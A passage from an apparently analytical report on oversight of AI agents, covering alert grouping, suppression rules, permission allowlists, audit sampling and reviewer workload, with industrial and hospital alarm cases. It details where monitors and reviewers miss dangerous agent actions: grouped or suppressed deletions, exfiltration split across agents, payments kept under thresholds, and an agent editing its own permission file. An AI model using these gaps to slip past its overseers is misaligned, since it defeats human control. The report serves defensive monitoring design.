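Ranking by the most severe member also works less well when groups are large, because a large group is more likely to contain a harmless alert that was wrongly given a top score. If 3% of harmless alerts get the highest possible score and these errors are independent, the chance that a group of 30 harmless alerts contains at least one such error is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. About 23 of the other 39 groups would then tie with the critical one for first place. With groups of five, only about 14% of the harmless groups would contain such an error.

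An operator who opens the top-ranked group and reads three members at random still has only a 10% chance of reading the deletion, even though the deletion's score put the group first. The interface needs to show the alert responsible for the ranking.

Products differ in how they set a group's severity. According to Splunk's *About the default aggregation policy in ITSI*, a group takes its title, description and severity from its first event by default. If a routine command opened the example group, the later deletion would not change any of them. Splunk's *Configure episode information and episode dashboards in ITSI* describes another setting, which keeps updating the group's severity to match its most severe event. Valdes and Skinner's software similarly keeps the highest priority that any alert in the group has had.

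Microsoft Defender uses a machine-learning model to rank incidents. The score depends on severity, how rare the alert types are, and how important the affected systems are. This could help when the monitor gives a dangerous action a low score. Deleting branches on a shared server, for example, may trigger a rare type of alert and affect an important system. But the model was trained on security incidents, so it may be less accurate for agents that cause damage by mistake. Defender marks incidents that score below 15% as low priority and shows them in grey, so a serious incident with too low a score would be easy to miss.

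### How groups hide events

A badly chosen group key can merge unrelated alerts. *Updating a Sentinel Analytic Rule Incident Grouping*, guidance from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), warns about grouping by internet address alone. All the computers in an office may share one public address, so every alert from the office could end up in the same incident. The same would happen if a company ran all its agents under one service account and grouped alerts by account.

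Grouping alerts by tool can be just as misleading. A shell command can list files or delete them, so operators learn little about what the agents did from a group called "shell commands". Operators may also be unable to find out why two alerts were grouped. Microsoft, for example, has described Defender's criteria for joining alerts as proprietary.

An operator can miss an alert because of when it arrives, even when the group key is right. When an operator acknowledges a group, others know that somebody is dealing with it, and the software stops escalating it. In incident-management software from the monitoring company Grafana, a new alert that joins an acknowledged group doesn't trigger the usual escalation. Suppose the operator acknowledges a group of alerts about ten routine repository commands at 10:00 and returns to other work. If the agent deletes the branches at 10:40, the alert about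 the deletion joins the acknowledged group and the software doesn't escalate it.

PagerDuty also sends notifications when it creates an incident, and its time-based grouping adds new alerts to incidents that someone has already acknowledged. In *Problem*, a post on a PagerDuty forum, daniel.s complained that after he acknowledged one high-severity incident, different high-severity incidents no longer alerted him. A reply suggested narrowing the service's grouping. The complaint fits the documented behaviour, but a single complaint can't show how common the problem is.

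Operators can make this worse by acknowledging many groups at once, which Grafana allows. This quickly clears 40 routine groups, but it also turns off escalation for any alert that joins them later.

Titles and summaries can also leave out the critical event. PagerDuty gives an incident the title of the alert that triggered it, so 29 routine commands and one deletion may appear under "Agent listed branches". A language model's summary will often be more informative, but if it describes what most of the alerts have in common, it is likely to leave out the one that differs.

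A count has the same problem, because it shows how many alerts there are but not whether any are of a new kind. Splunk's on-call software, as described in *Notification Aggregation*, switches to one notification a minute when three different incidents open within 60 seconds. That notification gives the number of incidents instead of announcing each one. An operator who gets 30 file-reading alerts every morning will see nothing unusual in a count of 30, even if one of them is about an upload to an outside server.

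### When only a joined view shows the problem

Too little grouping can also hide an attack. In their live data, Valdes and Skinner found an intruder who had been looking for weak points in a network for almost six days. The intruder used two neighbouring addresses and tried a few connections on each of 11 machines. The detector raised ten separate alerts about this, out of 4,439 in three weeks. Each looked like a minor probe of one or two machines, and the pattern became clear only when the software grouped all ten.

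The time window determines whether software can find such a sequence. The ten alerts were about 15 hours apart on average. By default, Splunk closes a group after two hours without a new event, so it would have split them up. Palo Alto Networks' *Incidents* describes much longer limits, under which a group stops accepting alerts 30 days after its creation, 14 days after its last alert, or once it contains 1,000 alerts. Those limits would have kept the six-day probe in one group, but not an attack with a month between steps.

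A flood of routine alerts could also fill a group before an important alert arrives. This can help, because the next related alert opens a new group, which may get the operator's attention again. But the operator then has to notice that the two groups belong together.

The steps of a slow sequence may come from different AI agents as well as different days. OpenAI's warnings in 2026, which were not linked, are a reason to take this risk seriously. In the earlier customer-records example, the export, compression and upload might each look like normal work, and an operator might not see the connection in the agents' separate logs. If the alerts were linked, the operator would see that the same data passed through all three agents.

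Widening every group to catch such sequences would hide more single events, so one set of groups can't handle both well. Valdes and Skinner's design suggests a solution, because it lets a company run several copies of the software with different settings. One copy could form small, short-lived groups for the operator's daily queue. Another could search weeks of alerts for shared files, access tokens or destinations, and notify the operator only when it finds a suspicious combination. The same alert would then appear in two places, which is a minor drawback if the second search produces few results.

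### Safeguards for groups

Each of these failures suggests a safeguard. The percentages below are calculations for the example group, not results from tests with operators.

The software should alert the operator again when an acknowledged group gains a new type of alert or a more severe one. A new type should trigger a notification whatever its score, so the operator could learn of the branch deletion even if the monitor scores it too low. But the types must be neither too broad nor too narrow. If both listing and deleting branches count as "repository command", the deletion won't count as a new type. If every small variation counts as new and each of the 40 groups gains two types a day, the operator gets 80 extra notifications a day.

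WA SOC advises against letting Microsoft's Sentinel, another security product, reopen closed incidents. It warns that this can bring back incidents analysts have already dealt with and attach new alerts to the wrong incidents. This objection is reasonable if any matching alert can reopen an incident. A company could allow reopening only for alerts of a new type or higher severity, or it could leave the old group closed and open a new one that links to it. The second option lets the operator see the new event without going through the old group again.

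The interface can also show the rarest member of each group. If the deletion is the only alert of its type among 30, the operator will see it every time instead of 10% of the time. If five types occur once each, showing one at random gives the operator only a 20% chance of seeing the deletion, so the interface should show all five. If an agent deletes branches 30 times, deletion could become the most common type in the group, but comparing each action with the agents' history over several months would still identify the deletions as unusual.

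Random sampling doesn't depend on the monitor's scores or on how the software defines a type. The software should choose the sample, because operators may otherwise read only the first few alerts. If a group of 30 alerts contains one harmful action, reading three at random gives only a 10% chance of finding it. If an agent takes that action once in each of seven such groups, the chance of finding it at least once rises to about 52%.

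The operator could instead read the highest-scoring member, the rarest member and one random member. If the score or rarity identifies the deletion, the operator is certain to read it. If neither does, one random choice from the other 28 alerts gives a chance of about 3.6%, which is worse than the 10% from three random choices. If *q* is the chance that the score or rarity identifies the deletion, the mixed selection does better when:

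*q* + (1 − *q*)/28 > 0.10

This is true when *q* is more than about 7%. Even a fairly poor monitor should exceed that, so the mixed selection is usually the better choice. It still needs the random member, because otherwise the operator would never see an action that was both common and low-scoring.

Summaries need a different check. The model could list the alerts behind each sentence, and ordinary software could then show the operator any alert missing from those lists. This would reveal a deletion that the summary left out, but not one that the model had described as "tidied up branches". For dangerous types of action, the interface should therefore show the original command next to the summary.

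Some alerts shouldn't be grouped. Prometheus lets a company send selected alerts through a separate route with its own timers, and turn grouping off on that route by setting the group key to a special value. A company could use this for alerts about actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared data, sending money or changing who has access to a system. If these account for 1% of the 1,200 alerts, the operator gets 12 separate alerts in addition to the groups, and can read all 12.

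According to the Prometheus documentation, switching grouping off is unlikely to be useful unless there are very few alerts. The list of exceptions to grouping therefore has to stay short, and each exception should depend on what an action does, not on which tool the agent uses. An exception for actions that delete data on a shared server would separate the branch deletion from the other 29 repository commands, whereas an exception for actions that use the shell might take all 30 out of the group.

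## Suppression rules, and when they hide what matters

An operator can open a group and find the dangerous alert inside it, but a suppressed alert leaves nothing to open.

Some suppression rules silence an alarm but leave it on a screen. Others remove it from the screen but keep a searchable record. A rule can also hold back an automatic response, such as a car's emergency braking. The distinction matters because in one of the accidents described below, part of the crew could still see the alarms that investigators called "inhibited".

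### The case for fewer alarms

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and couldn't get out. About five hours later a pipe failed, and around 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

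*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists too many alarms as one of several failings and concludes that they made the operators' response less effective. The control screens also gave no overview of the process, maintenance was poor, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The operators had hours to notice that the vessel was filling, and the alarms made that harder, although having fewer of them would not have opened the valve.

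Even if suppression had removed 90% of the alarms, the operators would have received one every 24 seconds, and their job would still have been difficult. So the refinery needed fewer alarms, better displays and an earlier decision to stop.

### Thresholds and deadbands

The simplest way to suppress alarms is to move the threshold. A medical intensive-care unit described in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* lowered its blood-oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88%. This makes sense if staff would do nothing for a patient at 89%. But a patient can then stay at 89% for hours without setting off an alarm, which hides a decline if that patient used to be at 97%.

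A deadband reduces repeated alarms from readings that hover around a threshold. Without one, a reading that wobbles between 89% and 91% sets off a new alarm each time it drops below 90%. Engineers call this chattering, and Emerson's *Suppressing Plant Alarms* defines it as more than four alarms within 60 seconds. With a deadband of two points, the alarm starts below 90% and clears only above 92%, so the wobbling reading produces one alarm.

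The deadband hides a second event that begins before the first has cleared. Suppose the reading falls to 89%, a nurse acknowledges the alarm, and the reading recovers to 91% before dropping to 80%. The original alarm never cleared, so the drop to 80% doesn't trigger a new one. A separate alarm at a lower limit, such as 85%, catches the second drop.

Suppose a monitor alerts when an agent's running risk score passes 0.6 and can't alert again until the score falls below 0.5. If the score goes from 0.62 to 0.55 and then to 0.95, the monitor sends one alert, at 0.62, and none at 0.95. Thresholds on single actions also miss harm that accumulates. An agent that makes 20 payments of $900 in a day moves $18,000 without crossing a $1,000 threshold, so the company also needs a limit on the day's total.

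### Delays before an alarm sounds

A delay rule triggers an alarm only if the condition lasts for a set time. A 15-second delay suppresses an alarm that would have cleared after 14 seconds, but it also makes every alarm that does sound, real or false, 15 seconds late.

Suppose a ward has 200 low-oxygen alarms a day, of which two are real emergencies and 120 clear themselves within 15 seconds. A 15-second delay removes those 120, so staff hear 80 alarms instead of 200 and precision rises from 1% to 2.5%. Staff also hear about each emergency 15 seconds later. In the first study by Bonafide and colleagues, ward nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond even after few false alarms, so the delay would add less than 3% to their response time. It helps patients if having fewer alarms makes nurses respond more than 15 seconds faster, which is plausible but, as the hospital evidence showed,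 hard to prove.

The effects of delays and thresholds also add up. The intensive-care unit that lowered its oxygen limit to 88% also lengthened the delay for the audible alarm from 10 to 15 seconds. If a patient's oxygen falls by one point every ten seconds, the alarm under the old settings sounds 10 seconds after the reading passes 90%, when it has reached 89%. Under the new settings, the reading takes 20 seconds to fall from 90% to 88% and the delay adds 15 more, so the alarm sounds at 86.5%, 25 seconds later than before, even though the delay itself grew by only five seconds.

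A delay can also miss an emergency if the condition comes and goes. If a patient's oxygen drops below the limit for 14 seconds out of every 20, the timer restarts each time and the alarm never sounds. Counting the total time below the limit over several minutes would catch it.

The main difficulty with delaying alerts about agents is that a delay suits conditions, which persist or clear, while most dangerous actions are events. A deletion takes a second, and the problem hasn't cleared when the command finishes, because the files are still gone. A delay is therefore safe for an alert such as "the agent has stopped responding" but dangerous for one about a deletion, unless the system holds the command during the delay.

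#### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had a rule called action suppression. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software withheld braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the person in the driver's seat could take over. Uber told investigators it added the rule because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

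The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second suppression then began. An audible alert sounded when the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the alert as simultaneous with the suppression, but the investigators' timeline puts it at the end.

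The suppression probably made the crash worse but did not cause it. By the time it began, avoiding the collision would have taken more braking than the design allowed, but IEEE Spectrum points out that the car could still have braked to reduce the impact. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the suppression started and hit her at about 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once would have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph under the car's own limit on how quickly braking could build up, and to about 23 mph under the higher limit Uber adopted after the crash. The limit on braking therefore mattered more than the one-second delay.

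The rule also depended on an attentive operator in the driver's seat. The agency determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. METRO Magazine reports that the agency also found an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Uber had accepted a delay in the software because the operator could intervene, but the software didn't warn her until it was too late.

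Uber later shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This doesn't prove that the delay had been unnecessary, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph and had fixed the way the software tracked people. But the better tracking removed much of the need for suppression. In a simulation by Uber, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time.

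### One alarm that hides another

Some rules let one alarm suppress another. If a tank has a "high" alarm at 80% and a "high-high" alarm at 95%, the second makes the first redundant. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post, calls this eclipsing. Suppressing the lower alarm is safe as long as it reappears when the level falls back to 90%, since the tank is still too full.

Suppressing alarms that share a cause is riskier. When a pump stops, the flow drops in every pipe it feeds, and a rule can suppress the low-flow alarms because the stopped pump explains them. If one of those pipes has also burst, the rule hides the low-flow alarm that is the only sign of the leak. Such a rule hides any unrelated fault that produces the same symptom as the first.

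An agent system might suppress alerts about failed connections while its network is down. If an agent tried to send customer records to an unknown server during the outage, the operator would want to know even though the attempt failed. The outage doesn't explain why the agent tried that server. A safer rule would suppress only failed connections to servers that the agents normally use.

### Suppression by operating state

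State-based rules change or suppress alarms according to what the plant is doing. For example, a rule might suppress a low-flow alarm while a pump is switched off, because the alarm is useful only when the pump is running. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) describes these rules for planned states, such as startup and shutdown, and for unplanned events, such as a compressor stopping. *From managing to optimizing alarms*, an article from the International Society of Automation, argues that a plant should aim for the right number of alarms for its current circumstances rather than a fixed number.

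Suppressing alarms based on the system's current state is probably the best of the suppression rules, because it removes alarms that carry no information. But it can hide a critical event when the software has the state wrong. Suppose a plant suppresses a tank's level alarm during cleaning, and a worker starts refilling the tank before anyone tells the software that cleaning is over. The tank can then overflow without an alarm.

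For agents, the state might be a planned database migration, during which deletions are expected. If a company suppresses all deletion alerts from 2:00 to 4:00 and the migration finishes at 2:30, the operator won't be alerted to deletions by any agent for the remaining 90 minutes. The company should instead limit the rule to the account that runs the migration and the tables on the migration's list, and have the rule end when the migration does.

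### Temporary shelving

Shelving means that an operator suppresses an alarm by hand for a limited time. It is useful when a broken sensor keeps raising alarms while it waits for repair. The alarm returns when the time runs out, even if the operator has forgotten it.

A shelved alarm hides any real event that happens while it is shelved. The risk grows at a change of shift, because the next operator may take silence to mean that all is well. Control systems therefore usually show a list of shelved alarms, and a careful team goes through it at handover. If the alarm's sensor is the only protection against a serious accident, someone also has to check the condition another way while the alarm is off.

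#### A temporary measure at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam's airport, and 228 of the 254 people aboard died. The radar software at Guam could warn controllers when an aircraft flew too low. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the system, had suppressed the warning across nearly all of Guam's airspace to stop nuisance alerts.

The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) shows how this happened. In March 1993, staff at Guam prepared settings that limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. Several FAA offices reportedly agreed to use these settings until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995. In July, an evaluation noted that the warning was inhibited, but nothing changed. In April 1996, a new version of the software went into use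 with the same settings.

The inhibition contributed to the accident but was not its main cause. Investigators found that a working system would have warned controllers about 64 seconds before the impact, enough time for them to alert the crew and for the crew to climb (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). The probable cause was that the captain did not brief or fly the approach properly and that the other two crew members did not monitor him effectively. A separate warning system on board called out the plane's low height, and the first officer told the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly. A warning from the controllers might have failed too, although it would have come earlier and from outside the cockpit.

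The FAA restored the warning at Guam 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day, or fewer than one an hour. So a few weeks' work could have made the warning tolerable, but the agency had gone without it for two and a half years.

The FAA then recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it and flew test aircraft at 23 of them. One flight revealed an area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was inhibited without anyone knowing. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, staff had not adapted the settings to a new radar. Reading the settings evidently hadn't been enough to find these faults, which is a good reason to test a warning system with a realistic event.

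#### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, a technician on the rig, testified that managers had kept the general alarm "inhibited" because they didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning (Reuters, *Key rig alarm disabled before blast*, 2010).

Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed this. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the company released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, along with part of an inspection report from that April, which found no inhibited gas detectors except those being serviced.

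The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that a number of detectors on the Deepwater Horizon were bypassed or out of order. According to the report, the chief electronics technician said it was standard practice to inhibit certain detectors so that they reported gas to the control panel without sounding an alarm. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* explains that crews do this in places such as a welding shop, where ordinary smoke could set off the alarm for the whole rig, and that the bridge still sees the detector's report.

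The inhibition didn't cause the blowout, and several gas alarms still reached the bridge. Shutting down the engines by hand might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area, but nobody on the bridge did so. The bridge crew had no training or procedures on when to use the emergency shutdown. The crew also failed to sound the general alarm, although procedure required it after two detectors had gone off. With the automatic alarm silenced, everyone else's warning depended on a decision that the people responsible were unprepared to make.

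The crew had also bypassed an automatic system that would have cut electrical power if the ventilation's safety features failed. The chief electrician had heard it had "been in bypass for five years". As at Guam, nobody had set a date for turning the protection back on.

### Rules about who may suppress an alarm

The process industries, such as refining and chemicals, now have standards for this. A British association of industrial equipment users first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. According to ISA (2019), the American standard ISA-18.2 appeared in 2009 and became the basis of the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014, which was then used in the 2016 revision of ISA-18.2.

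ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response. Before setting up suppression rules, engineers are supposed to ask of every alarm what the operator should do when it sounds. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, they delete the alarm or turn it into a message that nobody has to watch. This step, called rationalisation, removes non-actionable alarms openly, instead of leaving operators to silence them one at a time.

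EEMUA 191 judges a plant by the average number of alarms each operator receives in normal running:

| Average rate per operator | EEMUA 191's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

ISA-18.2 similarly treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood is when alarms come faster than the operator can handle them. The safety consultancy exida gives ten or more in ten minutes as an example. The operators at Milford Haven were receiving about 250 in ten minutes.

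By these targets, the example monitor's 202 alerts a day are too many for one person, since one would arrive about every two and a half minutes over an eight-hour shift. With both stages running, Anthropic's classifier would produce about 42 alerts on the same work, or one every 11 minutes, which is just acceptable. However, the targets come from experience with operators who compare a reading with a limit. An operator who has to read code may manage far fewer alerts, so the targets are best treated as an upper limit for people who monitor agents.

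The standards also control how staff suppress alarms. ISA-18.2 distinguishes alarms that an operator has shelved, those that a designed rule suppresses, and those out of service for maintenance. Someone with the right authority must approve the method, the system must record its use, and staff must review the alarms that remain suppressed. Shelving must expire automatically. The target for alarms suppressed outside these methods is zero.

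Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) says alarm settings change from one operator to the next because such procedures are lacking. Each change may be sensible, but after ten shifts nobody knows what the system would do in an emergency.

The Guam case failed almost all of these tests. Staff had agreed to the change without recording it, the suppression had no end date, and nobody acted when a reviewer saw it. The last failure shows that a review has to end in a decision. If a rule expires unless somebody renews it, the reviewer has to give a reason for keeping it and can't just note it and move on.

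These standards are based on what engineers learnt from accidents and from their own plants, and no trial has compared accident rates with and without them. But the controls on suppression take little effort, and the accidents at Guam and on Deepwater Horizon show how suppression can persist without such controls.

### A hospital that removed most of its alarms

Hospitals have measured the effect of suppression more directly. In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (2014), Whalen and colleagues changed the default alarm settings for heart monitors on one unit at Boston Medical Center. They widened the heart-rate limits and removed low-level warnings that had reset themselves. They also turned some warnings into crisis alarms, which a nurse had to respond to each time.

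Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 to 10,000 a week. The team looked for adverse events related to missed cardiac events and found none. Emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest fell by half, and staff and patients were more satisfied.

The drop in alarms is too large to be due to chance. The evidence on safety is weaker, because such emergencies are rare and the pilot covered a single unit without a control group. Even if none of a few hundred patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be around 1%, by the calculation at the end of this section. For the same reasons, the pilot doesn't show that the quieter monitors caused emergency calls to halve.

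Boston's approach has an advantage over simply raising thresholds because the unit removed some warnings but turned others into crisis alarms, which made those events harder to ignore. A team that cuts alerts about agents could likewise use some of the attention it saves on a few alerts that it now requires people to answer.

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* describes a smaller change that achieved less. An intensive-care unit adjusted its default alarm settings and gave nurses a training session, and the targeted alarms fell by 24%. But alarms for extra heartbeats rose by 65%, from 3,233 to 5,330, after the unit tightened its limit for them. The nurses' attitudes to alarms and their reported fatigue didn't improve. Perhaps a 24% cut is too small for nurses to notice, or their distrust of alarms persists even when there are fewer of them.

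### When a standing permission outlives its context

Agents add a form of suppression that control rooms don't have, an allowlist of actions the agent may take without prompting the user. A user can add a command to the list in the middle of a task by choosing "always allow." This resembles shelving, except that it usually has no time limit and the user is often in a hurry.

An allowlist works well for actions that can't do harm in any context, such as reading public documentation. It can let a dangerous action through when safety depends on something the permission doesn't specify. Suppose a developer reads a project's test script, sees that it is harmless, and allows the agent to run it from then on. If the agent later edits the script so that it also empties a database, the command keeps the same name, so the permission still applies and nobody gets a prompt.

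The conditions in which an agent runs can change while the command and the script stay the same. A developer may allow an agent to send code to a private repository, and a month later the company makes that repository public. An agent may also receive new credentials that give it access to live customer data. In both cases, the user's decision was reasonable under the earlier conditions.

A permission could store the conditions under which the user granted it. For the test script, the software can save a fingerprint of the file, a short value that changes whenever the contents change, and prompt the user again if the fingerprint no longer matches. For the repository, it can save the address and whether outsiders can read the repository. The software could also limit the permission to one project and one set of credentials.

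Expiry covers changes that nobody thought to list, and it takes little effort. A developer with 12 standing permissions that each last 30 days would get 12 renewal prompts a month. The developer might renew them all without reading, so each prompt should show something new, such as how often the agent used the permission and the most unusual command it let through. A permission the agent hasn't used for a month can simply lapse.

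When a learned classifier replaces most prompts, conditions and expiry dates still matter for the user's own rules if those rules apply before the classifier sees an action. An outdated rule could allow an action that the classifier never checks. Claude Code reduces this risk by switching off blanket permissions in auto mode, but narrow permissions can also become outdated.

### Events that should always reach somebody

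Some events are dangerous enough that no rule should be able to suppress them. The actions that shouldn't be grouped belong here as well, such as deleting shared data or sending money. A second set of events concerns the oversight itself, because suppressing those would hide every later problem:

- a change to the monitor, its thresholds or its suppression rules
- a new or wider permission, above all one that an agent created or edited
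- a monitor that stops working or stops receiving data
- an attempt to delete or alter the logs

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own permissions. Without intending any harm, it might add a rule to get past a permission prompt that keeps interrupting its task. The agent should therefore not be able to edit permission files, and alerts about changes to them should go to someone other than the user waiting for the task.

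People should be alerted when a monitor stops running, because they could otherwise mistake the lack of alerts for a sign that nothing is wrong. The monitor can send a regular signal while it runs, and an alert can go out if the signal stops.

The list of alerts that can't be suppressed has to stay short, like the list of exceptions to grouping. One test is whether the operator could still repair the damage after finding it in a weekly review. If so, the event can go through the ordinary rules. When the same alert on the list fires 500 times in an hour, the interface can limit the volume by showing it once with a count, as long as the operator can't dismiss it without looking.

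### Auditing what the rules suppress

Operators can't learn from alerts they never see, so someone has to review a sample of the suppressed alerts. The system has to record every suppressed alert and the rule that suppressed it. Software then draws a random sample, and a reviewer judges whether each alert should have been shown.

Suppose the reviewer reads *n* alerts and finds none that were harmful. Let *p* be the true share of harmful alerts among all those suppressed. The chance that a random sample contains none is:

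(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true share were any higher, a clean sample would be less likely still. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 harmless alerts, the true share could still be as high as 1%.

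The table applies this to a company whose rules suppress 100,000 alerts a month. The last column is based on an assumed rate of 2 harmful alerts per 10,000 suppressed, or 20 a month.

| Alerts sampled, none harmful | Upper bound on the share | Harmful alerts that could be hidden | Chance of sampling at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 18% |
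| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 45% |

Reviewing a sample of a few hundred suppressed alerts can expose a badly wrong rule, such as one that hides harmful actions 5% of the time, but it can't show that a rule is safe when harm is rare. Even a sample of 3,000, which would take 150 hours to review at three minutes per alert, would more likely than not miss all 20 harmful ones.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful alert in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes about 3/(*nd*). At the 13.6% rate that Anthropic's testers achieved, a clean sample of 300 means the harmful share could be as high as about 7%, not 1%. Reading 100 alerts properly gives a tighter bound than skimming 500. Auditors should do better than the testers because they know what they are looking for, but they also expect the alerts to be harmless, since a rule has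 already dismissed them.

A company can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling each rule separately. Suppose 99,900 of the suppressed alerts are about reading files and 100 are about deleting files in a temporary folder. A random sample of 300 will probably contain none of the deletions. If the reviewer instead reads all 100 deletions and 200 of the others, only the reviewer's own mistakes leave any doubt about the deletions, and the bound for file reading is 1.5%. New rules also deserve a larger sample in their first weeks, when nobody knows how they behave.

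If the reviewer finds one harmful alert in a sample of 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Knowing which rule let the harmful action through matters more than the new estimate, because the company can suspend that rule while it searches the record for everything else the rule suppressed.

Test events can cover cases too rare for sampling. As the FAA did with its test flights, a company can send a harmless imitation of a dangerous action through the system and see whether it triggers an alert. A team could simulate one deletion, one upload and one permission change after every change to the suppression rules. This tests only the cases somebody thought of, while random sampling can turn up others.

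The company can pool clean samples from several months, so ten monthly samples of 300 alerts lower the bound to 0.1%. This works only while the rules and the agents' work stay much the same. When the company adds a tool or moves to a new model, the earlier samples describe a system it no longer runs, so the count for the affected rules should restart from zero.

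## How many agent actions a person should review, and in what form

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each makes 20 tool calls an hour. A tool call is a request to run a command, open a page or use some other tool. If people review 10% of the 1,000 calls and spend two minutes on each, every hour that the agents run creates 200 minutes of review. That is full-time work for about 3.3 people.

With three reviewers, the backlog would grow by 20 minutes of work every hour. Four could keep up. If requests arrive at random and most reviews are short but a few are long, a standard queueing formula predicts that agents would then wait about two minutes on average for a review to start. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to about 24 seconds.

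The review time is the least certain number here. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured median times of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on how much the prompt showed. At 39 seconds each, 100 requests an hour would take slightly more than one person's full time. At 16 seconds, they would take about half of it, but people who decided that quickly approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A company can therefore make its staffing look adequate by assuming that people review quickly. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it.

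### When more review stops fewer dangerous actions

Sending every action to a person looks like the most cautious policy, but it can stop fewer dangerous actions than a selective one. The argument has four premises:

1. A reviewer can stop only what reaches them. Let *D* be the share of dangerous actions that the system sends to a person, and *r* the share of those that the person stops. Review then stops *D* × *r* of all dangerous actions.
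2. Sending more actions raises *D*, or at least doesn't lower it. Under full review, *D* is 1.
3. Sending more actions lowers *r*, because the reviewer has less time for each one or gets used to approving.
4. Somewhere before full review, *r* starts to fall proportionally faster than *D* rises.

If all four premises are true, *D* × *r* is highest at some point below full review. This conclusion depends most on the fourth premise. If full review raises *D* from 0.8 to 1, *r* has to fall by a fifth to cancel the gain. If *r* falls from 50% to 45%, full review stops 45% of dangerous actions instead of 40% and is the better policy, but if *r* falls to 35%, it stops only 35% and is worse.

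Whether a person should review every action depends on how well the monitor picks out dangerous ones. The example monitor from the first section flags about 202 of 10,000 actions and has a *D* of 0.95. Full review would raise *D* by only about 5% while giving the reviewer 50 times as much to read, and *r* would very likely fall. But if the company has no useful monitor and picks 2% of actions at random, full review raises *D* fifty-fold and would be worse only if *r* fell by more than 98%.

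Reviewing only the actions a monitor flags would stop more dangerous actions even if the reviewer never tired. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 randomly chosen actions from the queue each day without error and approves the rest unread. The reviewer stops about 0.95 × 100 / 202 = 47% of dangerous actions if the queue holds only the monitor's 202 alerts, but 1% if it holds all 10,000 actions.

This assumes that unread actions go ahead. If the system holds every action until somebody has read it, too much review slows the work but doesn't make it less safe, at least until users get impatient and switch the prompts off.

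The evidence for the third premise is thin. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts, but the two figures come from different people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* allows a useful comparison because it changed the number of prompts but not the number of actions that should be blocked. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or block all 18. Another reviewed only ten, selected by a model, which included all seven. The group that reviewed ten blocked 54% of the seven, and the group that reviewed all 18 blocked 60%.

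Nearly halving the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. But the group with 18 prompts spent less than two and a half minutes on them, probably too little to tire anyone, so the result isn't evidence about reviewers who handle hundreds.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

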